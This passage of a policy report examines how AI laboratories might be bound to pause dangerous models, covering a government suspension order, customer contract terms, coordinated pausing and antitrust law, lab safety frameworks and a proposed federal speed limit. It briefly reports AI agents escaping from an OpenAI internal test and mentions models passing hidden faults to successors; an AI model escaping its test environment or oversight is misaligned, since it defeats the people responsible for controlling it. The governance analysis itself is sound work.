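The same order would have achieved far less against models that people can download, such as Kimi K2.7 or Meta's Llama models. Even withdrawing a hosted model like Fable 5 couldn't undo what its users had already done. An attacker who had used it to write an exploit on June 10 would still have had the exploit on June 13.

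The speed also made the suspension broader than the order required. The government wanted to stop foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no system ready to verify its users. With one, it could have obeyed the order and kept serving many of them, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

### The work that continued

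The order controlled who could access two finished models. No published part of it limited Anthropic's training runs, computing power or development of its next model. American employees could still work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic evidently continued that work, because it built and tested the new classifier during the suspension.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access. On June 26 Lutnick exempted them from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Mayer Brown notes that his letter made no exception for Fable 5. The loss of access may have slowed some research, but the rule depended on employees' citizenship rather than the risk of their work, so an American could still have run a dangerous experiment.

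A customer contract offers no way to halt training, because there is no service to suspend until the model exists. A halt to training would also be harder to verify. On June 13 anyone with an account could confirm that Fable 5 had stopped answering, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic has stopped a training run. The order also would not have prevented an accident like OpenAI's in July, when agents escaped from an internal test.

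### The terms customers want now

Since June, law firms have advised customers to ask for better terms. No customer is known to have published a contract containing them, so it is unclear how many suppliers have agreed to them. Bristows says customers can negotiate better terms if the deal is large or strategic enough, which leaves most small businesses with the standard terms.

Spencer Fane recommends contracts deal specifically with export controls and other government restrictions, and that customers keep a tested plan for moving to another model. Bristows suggests customers stop suppliers from treating such restrictions as force majeure, and ask for lower fees if they have to fall back on a weaker model. Terms.Law's *AI Vendor Shutdown Problem* advises companies that build AI into their own products to promise their customers no more than their supplier promises them. Otherwise, an outage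 the supplier doesn't have to pay for could leave them in breach.

These terms would affect a future safety suspension in different ways.

| Term | Benefit to the customer | Effect on a safety suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time to prepare, or at least an explanation | Harmless if notice can follow the stop; dangerous if it must come first |
| A tested substitute model | Work continues | Less disruption, so less pressure to keep a risky model running |
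| Lower fees during an outage | No payment for missing service | The supplier loses money for each day it waits |
| A right to leave without penalty | Freedom to change suppliers | The supplier could lose the whole contract over one suspension |

Substitute models are the most promising of these for safety. A hospital that can switch to another model in an hour has little reason to lobby against a suspension, and a laboratory that knows this can stop sooner. The laboratory might lose some customers for good, but it wouldn't have to choose between keeping a dangerous model running and leaving hospitals without a working system. Substitutes help less if several laboratories have to withdraw their models at the same time.

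Lowering customers' fees for a suspension would make it more expensive for the supplier. In the example above, full relief would shift the $317,000 cost from the customer to the supplier. This would barely change how a laboratory responds to a government order, which it has to obey, but it could matter a great deal when the laboratory finds a danger that nobody else knows about. The effect would be small for Anthropic's usage-based customers, but would grow as more of them sign minimum-spend contracts.

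Suppliers should arguably pay something for outages. If outages cost them nothing, they have less reason to test their safeguards properly or to build a way to suspend only the risky users. The money would also compensate customers who had no part in causing the problem. But a laboratory should not pay more for stopping voluntarily than for waiting until the government forces it to stop, because that would give it a reason to wait.

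Spencer Fane also suggests giving customers remedies when a supplier admits that it has lost control of a model. Such a remedy could make a laboratory less open about incidents, as a harm clause in SpaceX's contract could. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the laboratory to report incidents whether or not it owes anyone money.

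## Proposals for laboratories to bind themselves to pause

No AI laboratory has announced a contract that obliges it to stop work because its models have become dangerous. The most developed design for one is coordinated pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. If a model failed a safety test, both the laboratory that built it and rival laboratories would pause. Much of the scheme's value comes from stopping the rivals, but this creates a legal problem because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

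### How coordinated pausing works

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the five steps of the scheme:

1. Evaluators test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and doesn't publish related research.
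3. The other developers learn of the failure, and they too pause work on similar models and hold back related research.
4. Developers investigate the dangerous ability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Coordinated pausing would apply to a model still in training, unlike the order against Fable 5 or the OpenAI safety committee's power over releases. Its ban on publishing would also make it harder for other laboratories to reproduce the dangerous ability during the pause.

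The scheme depends on good tests, because a dangerous model that passes a weak test wouldn't trigger a pause. It also depends on which models count as similar. Suppose a test shows that one laboratory's model can carry out a serious cyberattack on its own, but a rival's model of about the same size, built by a different method, passed the same test a month earlier. Treating the two as similar would cause the rival to lose months over a danger its own model hasn't shown, but if they don't count as similar, any laboratory could avoid a pause by stressing how its model differs. The contract would need to include a technical definition of similarity or give someone the authority to decide.

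Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in what would make a laboratory pause.

| Version | What binds the laboratory | Who could enforce the pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody | Low |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with the other developers | The other developers | Considerable |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that all the developers share | The auditor | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
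| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | The government | None for obeying the law |

Under a pausing agreement, the developers would hire a third party to test their models. They would tell one another about failures and pause until the thresholds were met. In the version with a shared auditor, each developer would promise the auditor to pause if its own model failed or if the auditor reported that another developer's model had failed.

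The auditor would be a much better choice to make the decision than SpaceX or OpenAI's board, because it would have no model of its own to sell. But if a laboratory ignored the auditor and went on training, the auditor would have to sue a company that paid its fees, which it might be reluctant to do. The other laboratories might have no right to sue, because they wouldn't be parties to that contract.

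### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds as illegal per se, without hearing any justification. An agreement among competitors to limit output usually falls into this group, and a joint pause looks very much like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause work but would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

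Safety may not be a defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act is based on the assumption that competition is good for the public, so a court may refuse to consider the argument that competition in AI is too dangerous.

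Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. Judges have also made exceptions where rivals must cooperate for a product to exist at all, as sports teams must when they agree on the rules of the game. The comparison is loose, because laboratories have sold AI models for years without a pausing agreement. An independent auditor with objective tests would probably help more, by showing that the laboratories weren't choosing for themselves when to hold back.

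Antitrust law could also make the contract unenforceable. American courts generally will not order a party to carry out an agreement that violates the Sherman Act. A laboratory that wanted to resume training early could therefore argue that its own promise to pause was illegal.

The companies would face lawsuits from private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses, and from state attorneys general, who can sue whatever the federal authorities decide. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of several rival companies responded favorably. Within two weeks, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. Public statements supporting the same idea don't prove an agreement, and nobody has published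 a contract between the four, but a signed agreement to pause would give the next plaintiff a far easier case.

Laboratories can cooperate in many ways without agreeing to pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead likewise expects most cooperation, such as testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, to survive an antitrust challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025. Such work could help laboratories discover a danger, but it wouldn't commit any of them to stop.

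### Official guidance, and the changes on offer

The two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have given laboratories little guidance to rely on. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into new guidance, and they later extended the comment deadline to May 21 (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). CEI, a free-market research group, used the inquiry to ask for guidance specifically on AI safety. Antitrust experts were still calling for such guidance in mid-November, so the agencies had apparently not issued any by then.

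Officials have been unenthusiastic about a broader exemption. In September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The same month, another senior US official was more open, saying enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). By October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

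Most experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies how it would probably respond to a specific plan. Laboratories could ask for one without waiting for Congress. A favorable letter would greatly reduce the risk of a federal case, but it wouldn't stop a subscriber or a state from suing.

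Congress could go further by amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. This law requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the plaintiff's actual losses for companies that notify the government. It doesn't protect agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review. A court could still find such a pause illegal, but only after examining it.

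The Law Reform Institute's draft Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act copies an existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. It would protect laboratories that exchange "information or assistance" to prevent or reduce a risk from a frontier model. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supports legislation to keep antitrust law from deterring joint work on AI security. The draft Act would clearly help with the third step of coordinated pausing, in which developers learn of a rival's failed test. It is less clear that a promise to stop training counts as "assistance".

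### Promises that a laboratory can change alone

A laboratory that decides on its own to pause runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement with a competitor. However, its promise to pause is weak because it can usually withdraw the promise as freely as it made it.

In its charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. As Felstead quoted it in late 2025, the charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, and leaves the details to later agreements. It doesn't define a safety-conscious project or name anyone other than OpenAI to decide which projects qualify.

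This pledge would require OpenAI to stop if a careful rival was ahead, but not if a reckless one was, so it isn't triggered by danger either. It also loses its purpose once OpenAI believes it has reached AGI first, as Brockman already did in September 2026. The promise to assist raises the antitrust problem again, because the rival would have to agree to the help.

The laboratories' safety frameworks come closer to a pause triggered by danger. OpenAI's April 2025 preparedness framework required the company to halt further development of a model with "critical" abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI paused some work on Astra but hasn't said whether the framework required this or its managers simply thought it wise.

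Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. In the revised policy, according to Time magazine, Anthropic promised a delay only if its leaders believed both that the company led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors pressed ahead.

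Anthropic has since repeated the point in an essay that Felstead discussed in June, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This is a forecast, so nobody could sue over it. Mowshowitz reads the company's October S-1 as taking a similar position.

Five weeks after filing the S-1, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it was delaying its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic can therefore be more cautious than its written promises require. But it can also be less cautious than it promised, since it changed the old promise when it no longer thought that promise sensible.

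There is a reasonable case for keeping promises flexible. A laboratory that signed a contract in 2023 might now be pausing over tests that experts have since discarded, while ignoring dangers that nobody foresaw. The parties can also agree to end a contract, as they did with the AGI clause. A contract would still be harder to abandon than a policy document, because one cautious party could refuse to release the others.

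The federal government has so far chosen to accept promises from AI companies rather than impose obligations on them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on September 30 that the president and six AI companies had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei's first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the general argument in September: laboratories should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In the November sequel, he outlined a law for developers of the most advanced AI, with five parts:

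- They would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without people.
- The government would be able to slow the frontier as a whole, including by blocking risky training.

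The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. A laboratory that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to study the model before it could pass hidden faults on to its successor.

Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous, which avoids the hardest argument in any safety contract, but the wait would also apply to harmless models. The laboratory could presumably sell the new model and continue other research during the wait, so its work would be interrupted much less than by a pause in all training. A law would still have to define "much stronger", or a laboratory might avoid the wait by making several modest improvements instead of one large one.

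Because the government would impose these rules, they would belong to Alaga and Schuett's fourth version and need no antitrust exemption. A court could order a laboratory to comply, and the laboratories couldn't cancel the duty among themselves. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter rules, and companies that obey the law to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. An injured person would therefore keep a right to sue that most of the contracts in earlier sections don't provide.

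### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their own benefit. Ferguson had made a similar accusation in September, arguing that AI companies wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

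The critics have good reason to be suspicious, because a slowdown is most attractive to a company that is already ahead. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed one. Karpf agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Rules that require audits and resident evaluators also take a larger share of a small newcomer's revenue than of Anthropic's.

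This objection is much stronger against the exemption than against the law. An exemption would let the leading companies meet privately to decide how fast everyone should move, and they might use the meeting to protect their profits. Under a public law, Congress would set the terms, and the companies would have to obey them even when they were inconvenient. The speed limit would also tend to bind the leader first, because the leader is most likely to have a much stronger model. If legislators worried about newcomers, they could apply the rules only to developers above a certain size.

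Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for asking too little. Mowshowitz supports keeping liability and leaving states free to regulate, but considers Anthropic's idea of good practice "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On that view, the law would be dangerous mainly because it would let Anthropic continue at nearly the same speed, and less because it would protect Anthropic from competition.

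### Clauses worth borrowing

A laboratory could also put safety terms into its contracts with suppliers and customers. Antitrust law is generally less strict about agreements between a buyer and a seller than about agreements between competitors. But SpaceX and Google both supply Anthropic and compete with it, so a promise to either might need more care. Several useful clauses already exist elsewhere.

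The construction industry has a tested way to have disputes decided independently. Standard contracts from FIDIC, the international federation of consulting engineers, provide for a board of neutral experts to settle them while building continues. The parties must follow the board's decision at once, even if one later challenges it in arbitration. An AI contract could give the same role to the auditor that Alaga and Schuett propose. But FIDIC's 2017 contracts give the board 84 days to decide, which would be far too slow for a dangerous model. A compute contract would have to let the laboratory stop immediately and require the auditor to confirm the danger within days.

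The closest models for payment relief come from government purchasing and natural gas. A standard clause in US government contracts lets an official order a supplier to stop work for up to 90 days. If the work resumes, the supplier can claim extra time and the costs the stop caused. A similar clause in a compute contract would make a pausing laboratory pay the data center's actual costs, such as loan interest, instead of the full price of idle chips.

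Gas buyers often have take-or-pay contracts much like Anthropic's compute commitments, but many gas contracts include a make-up right. A buyer that has paid for gas it didn't take can collect it later without paying again. If a laboratory with a similar right paid $1 billion a month for computing and paused for three months, it would still pay the $3 billion on time, so the supplier could meet its own debts. The laboratory would then receive three months of extra computing after the pause. The supplier would need spare capacity to provide it, and the chips would be older, so the laboratory might recover only part of the value. Suppliers would still probably accept this more readily than a cut in their income.

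American defense contracts offer a model for reporting incidents. They commonly require a contractor to report a cyberattack on its systems within 72 hours of discovering it, and to require relevant subcontractors to do the same. If OpenAI's first suspicions on June 27, 2026, counted as discovering the Hugging Face attack, a 72-hour clause in its compute contracts would have required it to tell its suppliers by June 30, three weeks before the public heard of the attack.

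The best precedent for giving outsiders rights comes from the clothing industry. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing brands signed a binding safety agreement with trade unions. Independent inspectors checked the factories, and the brands had to stop buying from suppliers that refused to make repairs. The brands also had to require factories to keep paying workers for up to six months if repairs forced a closure. The unions could take a brand to arbitration and did so twice. Both cases ended in settlements, one for $2.3 million.

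An AI version of the Bangladesh agreement could give similar rights to a body representing the public or a laboratory's own employees, who are more likely than outsiders to know when something has gone wrong. Laboratories willing to sign might be hard to find. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the agreement and helped to set up a separate program that the unions couldn't enforce. Gap objected mainly to the risk of being sued.
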